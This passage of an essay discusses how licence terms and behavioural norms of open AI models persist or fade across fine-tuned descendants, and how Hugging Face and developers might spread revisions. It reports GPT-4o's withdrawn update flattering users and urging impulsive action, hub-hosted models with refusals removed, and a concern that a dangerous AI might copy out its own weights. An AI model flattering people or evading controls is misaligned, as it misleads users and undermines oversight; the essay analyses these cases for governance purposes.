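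Mandatory declaration works better partly because it guarantees that every model has a label. A model whose ancestors never stated any terms is labelled "restrictive" by default, and the simulation counts its terms as settled. Some of these labels would impose restrictions that no developer had chosen.

Xu and colleagues would prefer records that travel with the model, such as licence information embedded in the weights or a register of which model came from which. A register could also provide a list of people to notify when the developer changes something, which modifiable licences lack. But it would have to include derived models whose makers never declared the parent model.

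### From models to applications

Jewitt and colleagues traced licences one step further, from models into the software that uses them. They took 9,112 popular models from Hugging Face and searched GitHub for Python files that named them. They then checked that the code ran a model and didn't just mention it in a comment, which left 136,375 confirmed projects using 6,999 of the models.

In 35.5% of the 128,568 links between a model and a project, the project's licence conflicted with the model's. In 85% of these conflicts, a project with a permissive licence used a model whose licence was written for machine learning. Only 0.4% of links from such models led to a project with the same kind of licence. Permissive terms were kept far more often, in 92% of links from models that had them. Jewitt and colleagues call this pattern "license drift" and think developers often treat a model like an ordinary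 software library.

The conflict rate depends heavily on the rules for counting conflicts. Jewitt and colleagues found a rate of 35.5% with their own rules, but 3.2% when they applied rules from an EU licensing tool to the same links, and 1.1% with rules from an earlier study. Neither of those other sets was designed for AI licences. Jewitt and colleagues added a requirement, common in such licences, that an application must include the model's original terms. But a project can name a model in its code and let each user download the weights from Hugging Face, which displays the original licence. It is debatable whether such a project has removed any terms, since it never distributes the weights.

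By one calculation, 86% of the conflicts would disappear if the projects chose a different licence. Relicensing would make the restrictions visible again but would not change how the software runs.

Both audits measure visible terms. Neither tested how models respond or checked whether anyone was using one for a forbidden purpose. Xu and colleagues add that a legal duty may continue after the evidence of it has disappeared, and that a visible restriction may be unenforceable. The half-life of 1.31 hops therefore does not estimate how quickly norms fade, and a norm may well outlast the licence terms. If the hospital uploads its fine-tune and leaves the licence field blank, the restrictions disappear from the record at once, but the model may still give both camps equal space. Even if the hospital copies the licence faithfully, the medical training may have weakened the model's refusals.

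Researchers could measure how often licence terms and old norms persist by drawing a random sample of descendants at each step away from the original model, recording their licences and asking them all the same questions. The results would show whether models with complete records behave more like their ancestors than models without them. They would also show how many descendants still follow an old norm but have nothing in their public records that would help the original developer find them.

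## What model hubs have done about outdated or unwanted models

A model hub stores the files and runs the pages where people find them, so it can reach users whom the original developer cannot identify. Hugging Face has several tools that could help retire an old norm, but so far it has mainly used them against models that someone considered harmful. It leaves most decisions about old and new versions to the people who upload models.

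### The tools and the people they reach

Either the uploader or the hub can remove a model. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) allow the company to take content down at any time, at its own discretion, if it has a concern. Removal stops new downloads from that page. Many existing programs fetch a model from the hub by name, and these may fail the next time they try. A hospital with the file on its own disk can keep using it, and any fine-tune the hospital has uploaded stays on the hub.

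Under the same terms, anyone who makes a model public gives every user a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to use and adapt it through the hub's services. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors platforms' terms, recorded in *Public Repository Irrevocable User License* that the clause was still there in May 2026. But under the terms, a model with its own licence also remains under that licence, so it is unclear what would happen on the hub if a developer revoked one of the modifiable licences that Gagnon and colleagues propose.

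A developer can instead make people ask for access. Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* describes how an organisation can do this for a group of its models. Users agree to share their contact details with the organisation, which can approve requests automatically or one by one, download a list of the people with access, and withdraw anyone's access later. Withdrawing access only prevents further downloads. The list is more useful when a developer revises a model, because the developer can write to existing users, including those who have made other models from it. But the developer has to set this up before release, and it will not learn about people who get the model from someone else's copy.

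Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that an uploader can add a tag that puts a warning on the model's page saying it is not for all audiences. Visitors can click through the warning. Other people can report a model, which opens a public discussion. Hugging Face's *Moderation* lists the possible reasons for a report as an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that does not work, or "other". None of these fits an outdated norm very well, but a developer could use the discussion to tell the hospital about its revision. Later visitors might also read it, but a program that downloads the model automatically would not.

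Hugging Face can also make a model harder to find, because its content policy allows "Unranking the Content" (ConductAtlas, *Hugging Face may unrank Content*, 2026). This affects only people who are still searching for a model. Since May 2026, a "Base only" switch has also let users hide every fine-tune, adapter, merge and compressed copy from the list of models (Hugging Face, 2026). The switch leads people to original releases, which do not always have the newest norms. For example, someone using it to find R1 would see DeepSeek's censored model but not Perplexity's R1-1776.

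The base model tag is part of the model card, the file that describes a model. The hub uses the tag to show the parent model on the descendant's page, and lets anyone list the parent's declared descendants. This gives a developer a partial list of the people who have built on its model, but the documentation presents the feature as a search aid and doesn't describe any way to message them all.

The tool that comes closest to retiring a model is a model-card field called `new_version`. The owner of an older model enters the name of the newer one, and a banner linking to it appears on the older model's page, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. If the newer model also has a successor listed, the banner links straight to the latest version. A developer that filled in the field at each release could direct visitors from any old version to the model with its current norms.

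The field is optional, and Hugging Face staff sometimes ask owners to use it. In *Point to newer version*, victor proposed adding it to a model's card. In *add metadata for new version*, davanstrien made a similar proposal to a different owner, who accepted it. The banner reaches new downloaders who open the page in a browser, but not people who already have the model. The documentation describes it only for the older model's own page, so visitors to the hospital's fine-tune would not see it.

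To reach existing users, a developer could replace the files under the old name instead of publishing a new model. Software that requests a model by name usually fetches the newest files unless whoever wrote it specified a version. This is as close as an open model comes to an automatic update. But the replacement could break prompts and adapters that a company had built for the old weights, and the company might not know why. Anyone could also still get the old files, because a Hugging Face repository includes its entire revision history.

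### Removals that left copies behind

On April 15, 2024, a team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, a family of language models. It withdrew them about a day later, saying it had forgotten the toxicity testing that Microsoft requires before release. Other people had already downloaded the weights, and they re-uploaded them to Hugging Face under their own accounts, as the Apache 2.0 licence allowed. Anyone who has used the model since has probably used one of those copies. Microsoft also deleted its own page, which was the most obvious place for a banner pointing to a corrected version.

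In June 2022 Hugging Face itself restricted access to GPT-4chan, then blocked downloads completely. The AI researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had made it by training an open model, GPT-J, on posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racist abuse. He had then let bots running the new model post thousands of messages there. People had downloaded the model more than 1,000 times before the block, and copies continued to circulate elsewhere. Its page stayed online, so people who followed an old link could learn that Hugging Face had blocked it.

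Runway, the company that published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022, deleted the model's original page at the end of August 2024 without a public explanation. Programs that downloaded the model from that page failed until someone changed the address. Users soon uploaded the files again, so the deletion did little to reduce the model's availability. The maintainers of one widely used copy describe it as a mirror with no connection to Runway.

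Advance notice of a removal is fair to uploaders, but it also gives other users time to organise and copy the models. In May 2025 Civitai, a hub for image generators, announced under pressure from payment processors that it would ban models designed to imitate real people. It gave the original uploaders a short period before removing the models. Users coordinated on the chat service Discord to archive the models and moved them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

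Removing old models from a hub is a poor way to spread a revision, because the popular models that matter most for its reach are also the ones people are most likely to have copied.

### Harmful models and outdated ones

Hugging Face prohibits some harmful models. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes its ban on content designed to damage computer systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and on content that attempts to generate malicious code.

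Hugging Face enforces these rules unevenly. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the online publication Transformer, reports that in July the hub held more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. In early October the company took down one that its maker had openly marketed for cyberattacks. Other models by the same person stayed up, as did similarly described models by other people. The company did not answer questions about why it had removed that one and not the others.

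Part of the difficulty is that the rule depends on what a model is designed for. Someone might remove a model's refusals in order to commit crimes, or just to get answers to ordinary questions. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process turns a model into "an answering machine" and nothing more. To judge a maker's purpose, a hub has to look at how the maker presents the model. The code-sharing platform GitHub does this openly, and the factors in its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* include a project's marketing and documentation. Under this kind of rule, a hub might remove one model and keep an identical one because the second had a more discreet description.

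In July 2026 a European watchdog found that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). Only 3% had any moderation. If the hub struggles to control models that can do this, it is unlikely to track which chat models follow outdated norms.

404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* describes research by Michael Veale of University College London and Robert Gorwa of the WZB Berlin Social Science Center on how Hugging Face, Civitai and other platforms moderate models. Models are hard to moderate because they can contain unwanted material, such as a person's likeness, and can also be used for purposes nobody has thought of. A moderator can judge a photograph by looking at it, but has to run a model and guess which requests will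 reveal a problem. Staff who tested the hospital's model only on medical questions would never see the old election norm.

The headline case in 404 Media's article also shows that removing models can be politically difficult. A hub that removes AI models imitating China's leader but keeps similar models of a US president will be asked whose complaints it takes seriously, whatever its reasons. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes an approach that considers the tensions in each context and is open to discussion with the community. That may work for a few prominent disputes but would be hard to apply to millions of models.

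Hugging Face appears to have no rule about retiring models whose norms are merely outdated. None of the clauses quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* requires an uploader to label, update or withdraw a model because the original developer has revised its norms. The policy lets the company moderate other kinds of content as machine learning develops. This could cover outdated norms, but ConductAtlas notes that the clause doesn't set criteria, a procedure or a notice requirement.

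The company's reasons for its policy don't point towards such a rule either. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) treats consent as central, particularly over what users see and how the platform represents people's identities. That is a good reason to remove sexual images of someone who never agreed to them, but a much weaker one for removing a model that gives both sides equal space in an answer about an election. The company also says it prefers users and owners to resolve conflicts together, "intervening only when necessary".

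A hub can deal with outdated versions without treating them as misconduct, as software registries do. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, a maintainer can mark an old version as deprecated. The version remains available, but anyone who installs it sees the maintainer's message. A similar message for models would reach people who download them through a program and never see a banner on a web page.

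### A change of owner

The future of these tools may soon depend on NVIDIA, which agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Huang (2026), promises that the hub will stay open to every model builder and that users will not need NVIDIA's chips. He also expects NVIDIA to help improve safety and model evaluation. The announcement contains no commitment on content policy or search ranking.

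NVIDIA expects to complete the sale in the first half of 2027, according to 华尔街见闻. The US Justice Department is asking whether the sale would give NVIDIA control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).

Hugging Face showed no sign of a new content policy in the first weeks after the announcement. Its existing policy is dated April 10, 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change to it by October 21, 2026. Hugging Face could change it quickly, however, because users who keep using the site for ten days after a new version appears are treated as having accepted it.

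NVIDIA also has an interest in which models people choose. It has published more than 500 models on the hub, and Huang calls it the largest contributor of open models and data there. If Hugging Face started labelling some models as outdated or ranking them lower, NVIDIA, as its owner, would be judging competitors' models as well as its own.

### Notices for declared descendants

Hugging Face could do more for revisions by combining two fields it already has, `new_version` and the one that declares a model's ancestry. If the developer in the election example published revised weights, it could name them in the old release's `new_version` field and add a sentence about what had changed. The hub could then post a notice on the page of every declared descendant of the old release and send the same notice to each descendant's owner.

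The hospital would then learn of the revision even if the developer didn't know about the hospital. A clinic considering the hospital's model would see the notice before downloading it. Neither would have to act on the notice. They couldn't just switch to the new version, because it lacks the medical training, so the notice would be more useful if it linked to a patch, some training examples or a paragraph for the system prompt. For the few most popular descendants, messaging the maker personally might work better than a notice.

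Missing declarations would limit the scheme, especially for more distant descendants, because one missing link cuts off every model below it. In a hypothetical example, a model has 600 descendants one hop away, 300 two hops away and 100 three hops away. If uploaders declare a model's parent 80% of the time at every hop, the notice reaches 480 of the first group, 192 of the second and 51 of the third. It reaches 723 of the 1,000 descendants overall, but the share falls from 80% at the first hop to 51% at the third.

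Hugging Face could make the base model tag compulsory, much as Xu and colleagues simulated for licences. This would stop uploaders from forgetting the tag, but they could still enter a false one. Inferring the base model from a model's behaviour, as Ogawa and colleagues did, would help only a little, because a hub relying on it would send many notices to the wrong people.

Exact copies on the same hub are easier to find. A hub can calculate a digital fingerprint for each file, and identical files have identical fingerprints, so it could put a notice on a mirror of WizardLM-2 even if the uploader had declared nothing. But compressing or fine-tuning a model changes its fingerprint. Hugging Face also cannot put notices on copies stored on other hubs or on a hospital's own server.

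Distilled students would often get the wrong notice, because the base model tag is meant for the model that was fine-tuned, not the teacher. Users of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B would get notices about Alibaba's revisions but not DeepSeek's. Uploaders can also list their training datasets on the model card. If a dataset on the hub consisted of an old model's answers, the hub could copy a notice from the dataset's page to every model that listed it. This would still miss students whose makers kept their data private, including any trained on a closed model's answers without permission.

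Many people would also ignore the notices. Someone who deliberately removed a model's refusals would have little reason to adopt better ones. The owner of a model merged from several others could get notices about all of its ancestors, and might soon ignore them like other automatic emails. Hugging Face could run a modest trial to test whether the notices work. It could show them on a random half of a model's declared descendants for six months, then compare how many owners in each half published an update and how many visitors went on to download the revised model.

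The strongest objection to labeling a model outdated is that the hub would be ruling on norms. Calling a model outdated implies that the new norm is better, and people may disagree about that. Hugging Face could avoid some of this problem by reporting only that the developer has published a revision, linking to the developer's explanation, and leaving search rankings unchanged.

Even a neutral notice would favour somebody. R1-1776 is Perplexity's version of DeepSeek's R1, made to remove DeepSeek's censorship. DeepSeek has since published an updated R1, and under this scheme it could put a notice on R1-1776's page inviting users to switch to that newer model. If Hugging Face blocked the notice, it would be judging DeepSeek's norm on censorship. If it also let Perplexity send notices to other descendants of R1, it would have to decide who else could send them, and a group that wanted more political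 censorship could ask for the same right.

As a compromise, Hugging Face could accept notices only from the developer of a declared ancestor and let each descendant's owner dismiss them. Perplexity could remove DeepSeek's notice from its page, and the hospital could remove the one about elections. The owners who disagreed most with a revision would be the most likely to hide the notice from their users, but Hugging Face would not have to decide who was right.

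## Arguments over whether old norms should be replaced everywhere

A notice on the hospital's page would leave the hospital free to ignore it. Anyone who wants every copy and descendant to follow the revised norm, whether or not the holder agrees, needs a stronger argument. It has three premises:

- Revisions on the whole make norms better.
- The participants in a consultation have the standing to set norms for people who use descendants, and not just for the developer's own customers.
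- Old norms do harm while they stay in circulation, both directly and by shaping opinion and the data that later models learn from.

Even if all three hold, forcing the change also has to do less damage than the old norm does.

### Whether revisions make norms better

Developers often revise a norm because people have complained about it or a new use has exposed a gap, so it is reasonable to expect some improvement. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was an exception. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and they changed the system prompt that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous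 version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI released the update.

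A supporter of replacement could correctly answer that OpenAI had not revised a norm, because the Model Spec already discouraged flattery and the training produced the opposite. But a descendant would receive the weights and not the Spec, and weights from a botched training run come in the same kind of file as weights from a good one. The test users' approval is also a reason to be cautious about consultations. Participants in OpenAI's survey ranked individual answers, and a person can prefer the more flattering answer every time without wanting a model that flatters them.

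If GPT-4o had been an open model whose copies all had to update at once, every copy would have been flattering its users by that Friday. A holder who installed updates a week late would never have run the flattering version. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over the preceding year, so one withdrawal is no evidence that revisions usually make a model worse. But a developer's mistake can reach all its users at once, and forced updating would spread it to people running their own copies too. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first notice of the withdrawal, promised features that would give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves, and holders of open weights already have that control over their copies.

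Users noticed the flattery within days, but a revision made under commercial or political pressure may be harder to reverse because the pressure continues. Law professor Gilad Abiri describes both kinds of pressure in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published in the California Law Review. OpenAI resisted advertising for two years, then announced personalised advertisements in January 2026. In February, the US Department of Defense demanded unrestricted access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then made Anthropic the first American company to be designated a supply-chain risk.

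Neither episode is evidence that a developer rewrote a norm in a model's weights, but both make it easier to imagine one doing so. Abiri thinks voluntary principles last until they become inconvenient, and a developer who could update every copy could spread a more convenient version to all of them.

### Whom a panel can speak for

Surveying people doesn't give anyone the authority to act for them, even though a random sample of 1,000 can estimate a population's views to within about three percentage points. Abiri argues that no democratic body has the authority to decide the principles that govern AI behaviour, and calls this the "political community deficit". Anthropic explains its reasoning at length in Claude's constitution, but that doesn't make the company answerable to the people its decisions affect. Abiri thinks well of Anthropic's 2023 consultation and criticises the company for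 leaving it out of the 2026 constitution, but would give the final say to public institutions, which no company's panel can replace.

In *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, Belshaw distinguishes open licensing from open governance. Anyone may read, copy and adapt an openly licensed norm. Under open governance, the people a norm affects also help write and revise it, and can hold its authors to account. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are both in the public domain, but each company decides what its document contains. An open licence lets the hospital adopt, ignore or rewrite the revised norm, and gives the developer no right to impose it.

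The two panels also left out most of the world. Anthropic limited its panel to US adults, and OpenAI limited its panel to people who read English. If the hospital is in Senegal and its patients read only French, none of them could have joined either panel.

Supporters of replacement can reasonably reply that nobody elected the employees who wrote the old norm either, and that a norm 1,000 people have examined has a better claim than one a few employees chose. Doubts about the panel are therefore a poor reason to prefer the old version, though they are a better reason not to force the revision on anyone. The hospital at least accepted the old model when it downloaded it, but nobody there has accepted the revision. The patients accepted neither version and have a strong claim to a place on the panel, but the developer can't invite people it doesn't know about.

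### Whether old norms shape opinion

Some old norms do more direct harm than others. A habit of curt refusal annoys people, while an outdated way of talking to a distressed teenager could be dangerous. The argument about opinion is more general, because it would apply to any norm on a contested subject. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. If conversations with an AI can change beliefs, a model with old norms might also keep people attached to outdated beliefs.

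*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how such influence could reinforce itself. Users tell a model what they believe. The developer trains the next version on what users have said, and that version repeats their beliefs to everyone. Each user becomes more confident, taking the answer as independent confirmation even though it partly reflects their own opinion. The developer then trains another version on what these more confident users say.

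Their mathematical model has N − 1 people and one AI, all trying to estimate an unknown quantity from imprecise private measurements. The AI gives weight λ₁ to each person's stated belief, and each person gives weight λ₂ to the AI's. The group becomes locked in to a false answer if:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the left side is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, well over the threshold. When the researchers set the left side to 1.1, the group settled on a false value in all 15 simulations. At 0.9, the group moved towards the truth.

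The team then had 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano, play people with opinions on four contested questions from Reddit, such as whether a falling population is good for future generations. In every round, another copy combined everyone's views into a single statement, and the simulated people revised their views after reading it. On all four questions, the group ended up near one extreme. But the simulated people had instructions about how far to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence.

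For evidence about real people, Qiu, He and colleagues used WildChat, a year of conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI's models through one site. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were. On their main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three switches to a newer GPT version. Over the whole period, though, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures suggested that new versions reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

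This research often doesn't fit old open-weight models well. A frozen copy doesn't learn from its users, so λ₁ is zero and the feedback loop can't start. If anything, the WildChat result is a reason to worry about frequent updates, since the changes appeared when new versions were released. A frozen copy can still give a million people the same dated answer, and many may believe it, but their belief won't make the copy repeat it more confidently.

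The loop could also be indirect, with people publishing an old model's answers online and a developer later collecting them to train a new model. The distillation experiments make this plausible, because a handful of examples on a censored subject was enough to transfer the censorship. But neither the mathematical model nor the WildChat data measures how much new training data comes from models with outdated norms.

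Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied something closer to a model that falls behind. In their simulation, circumstances change steadily, people adjust their values to keep up, and a personal assistant pulls each person back towards the values it has learned from that person's past. In the long run, the distance between a person's values and the ones that would suit current circumstances is:

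lag = (v / w) × (1 + p / u)

Here v is how fast circumstances change, w is how readily the person learns from experience, p is how strongly the assistant pulls, and u is how quickly it updates its picture of the person. By default p and u are equal, so the person lags twice as far behind as someone without an assistant. If the assistant updates at a tenth of the default rate, the lag is 11 times as large as without an assistant. If it never updates, the person keeps falling further behind.

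This result supports the worry about stale norms only indirectly. In the simulation, the assistant's picture of one user goes stale, rather than the norms in its weights, and a downloaded copy that remembers its user could keep that picture current. The simulation also assumes that some set of values suits each moment best and that people do well to catch up with it. Tomašev and colleagues say they are not making an ethical claim, and note that resisting social change may sometimes be a moral necessity. In another version of the simulation, the developer's written values pull on everyone, and local cultures became less distinct even when people had little influence on one another. Putting one revised document into every descendant would add to that pull.

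### What copies beyond recall protect

Users of a hosted model have little say when its developer replaces it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, restored it after users objected, and retired it in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Campaigners valued the way of working and the relationship they had built with the model, and disputed whether the newer one was an adequate replacement. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), another study of the campaign, quotes a user who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

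Posts under a campaign's hashtag can't show how many users agreed with it. OpenAI also had a protective reason to prefer GPT-5, which it considered less likely than GPT-4o to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. Readers might see the campaign as proof either that users needed this protection or that they should have decided for themselves. In both cases, the campaigners depended on OpenAI for access to GPT-4o, whereas a community that rejects a revision to an open model can keep the old version without persuading anyone.

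Old copies also let researchers check what a model used to do. *AI Model History Is Being Lost* warns that once a hosted model is retired, nobody can use it again. For example, according to Wu, the latest fixed version of GPT-4o that OpenAI offers to programmers dates from November 2024, with no equivalent for the later versions that ChatGPT users knew. An outsider who wants to know how those later versions answered political questions has to rely on saved conversations, whereas anyone can still ask the original gpt-oss new questions.

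An archive could preserve this record without leaving old norms in general use. *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history* (2024) calls for retirement methods that balance a developer's interest in restricting access against the needs of research. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The promise doesn't give outsiders access, so they have to trust Anthropic to keep it. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, objects that keeping the weights of a severely dangerous AI could be reckless, since someone might steal them or the AI might copy them out. That is a good reason to make exceptions for such models, but not to delete a model because it describes elections in an outdated way.

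The argument from variety is weaker than it appears, because Qwen's many descendants could all share the same outdated outlook. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that models from different developers often converge on similar answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree, a tool and other things in one word. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers for a tree, compared with 31% of first answers in an older survey of US students. Models from the same family also shared unusual answers more often than Parikh's statistical baseline predicted.

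Models that hobbyists had tuned, often to give them a personality, were less predictable than those from the leading US labs. Much of the difference came from randomness in how the models choose words. WizardLM-2, which Microsoft withdrew but which survives in other people's copies, gave some of the most unusual answers in the normal test. When Parikh reduced this randomness, its answers became the most conventional of all 105 models.

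Other researchers dispute how uniform models are. In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and their answers fell into two main groups. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models and found more than two groups on all 12 topics. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found strong convergence in 13 languages, but switching to another model still gave more variety than asking the same one again. Answers from the same model scored 0.857 for similarity, while answers from different models scored 0.750.

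A favourite tree is also very different from a norm, and models can disagree sharply about politics, as R1 and R1-1776 do about Taiwan. So the norms in use vary far less than the number of descendants would suggest, but they do vary. Forcing one developer's latest revision into every descendant would make their norms more current, but it would also make the models more alike.

### A demeaning default and a political restriction

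Suppose the old release usually writes disabled characters as helpless and grateful. Participants in the consultation want these characters to have jobs, opinions and faults, and the developer agrees. The case for replacing the old norm everywhere is strong because the norm demeans people who didn't choose the model, few would defend it, and users can still ask for a helpless character.

Even here, a general panel may not be the right judge. Anthropic's scoring method protected the groups that voted differently from each other, but a minority spread across both groups could still be outvoted. If disabled people made up 5% of each group and all rejected a proposed principle that everyone else supported, the principle would still score 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90, far above the cut-off of 0.723.

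Revisions can narrow political speech, as DeepSeek's did. SpeechMap.ai, a non-profit organisation, put 50 questions that are sensitive in China to several versions of DeepSeek's models. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports that the share of complete answers in Chinese fell from 52% for V3, released in December 2024, to 30% for R1 in January and 2% for the updated R1 in May. The project attributes this to growing government attention after DeepSeek's success, though its evidence is circumstantial. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara found in their audit that even the January version tended to omit references to government accountability and civic mobilisation.

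DeepSeek couldn't install the May update to R1 on other people's machines, and the original still has far more downloads. That would disappoint a developer trying to spread a revision, but it is fortunate for people who want a full answer in Chinese that the older version is still available. A forced update might also have overwritten R1-1776, which Perplexity had made from the original.

Could a rule let a developer force the change to the stories but not the one to the political answers? The table compares five possibilities.

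| A developer may force a revision only if... | Would this allow the new stories? | Would this allow DeepSeek's update? |
|---|---|---|
| A public consultation supports it | Yes | Yes, if DeepSeek held a consultation and got the result it wanted |
| It prevents harm | Yes | Yes, if the government decided what counts as harm |
| It has nothing to do with politics | Perhaps not, since people disagree about whether portraying minorities is political | No |
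| Users can override it with an instruction | Yes | Yes, if the official line were a default that users could switch off |
| It treats all sides alike and the model still answers as many questions | Yes, unless it caused more refusals | No |

The proposal for modifiable licences includes a version of the harm test, but almost any censor can claim to be preventing harm. Letting users override a revision is a better safeguard, but many won't know there is a revision to override.

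The last rule separates the two cases best, and it needs both parts. In Chinese, the updated R1 also gave stock answers about Donald Trump's dispute with Harvard, Boris Johnson's time in office and India's record on free expression. DeepSeek could claim to treat all countries alike, because the model gave little information about any of them. Counting complete answers would reveal the problem, since they fell from 15 out of 50 to one. Testers would also have to check each language separately, because the English answers became slightly more open.

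But the same rule would block some good revisions. OpenAI's protections for teenagers and its limits on tailored political messages both require the model to refuse more often. Exceptions could allow these revisions, but someone with the kind of authority the panels lack would have to decide which exceptions to grant. Abiri would look to public institutions for that authority. In DeepSeek's case, the obvious one is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates what people there can say online.

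A rule also can't stop whoever controls the update mechanism from misusing it. Any system that could install better stories on the hospital's computers could also install political censorship, and a government that can make a developer change its norms can also make it ignore the rule. It is safer to let the holders of copies apply the rule themselves. The developer would publish each revision with its test results, and the hospital would decide whether to install it. Some hospitals won't bother to install it, and their disabled patients will keep getting the old stories.
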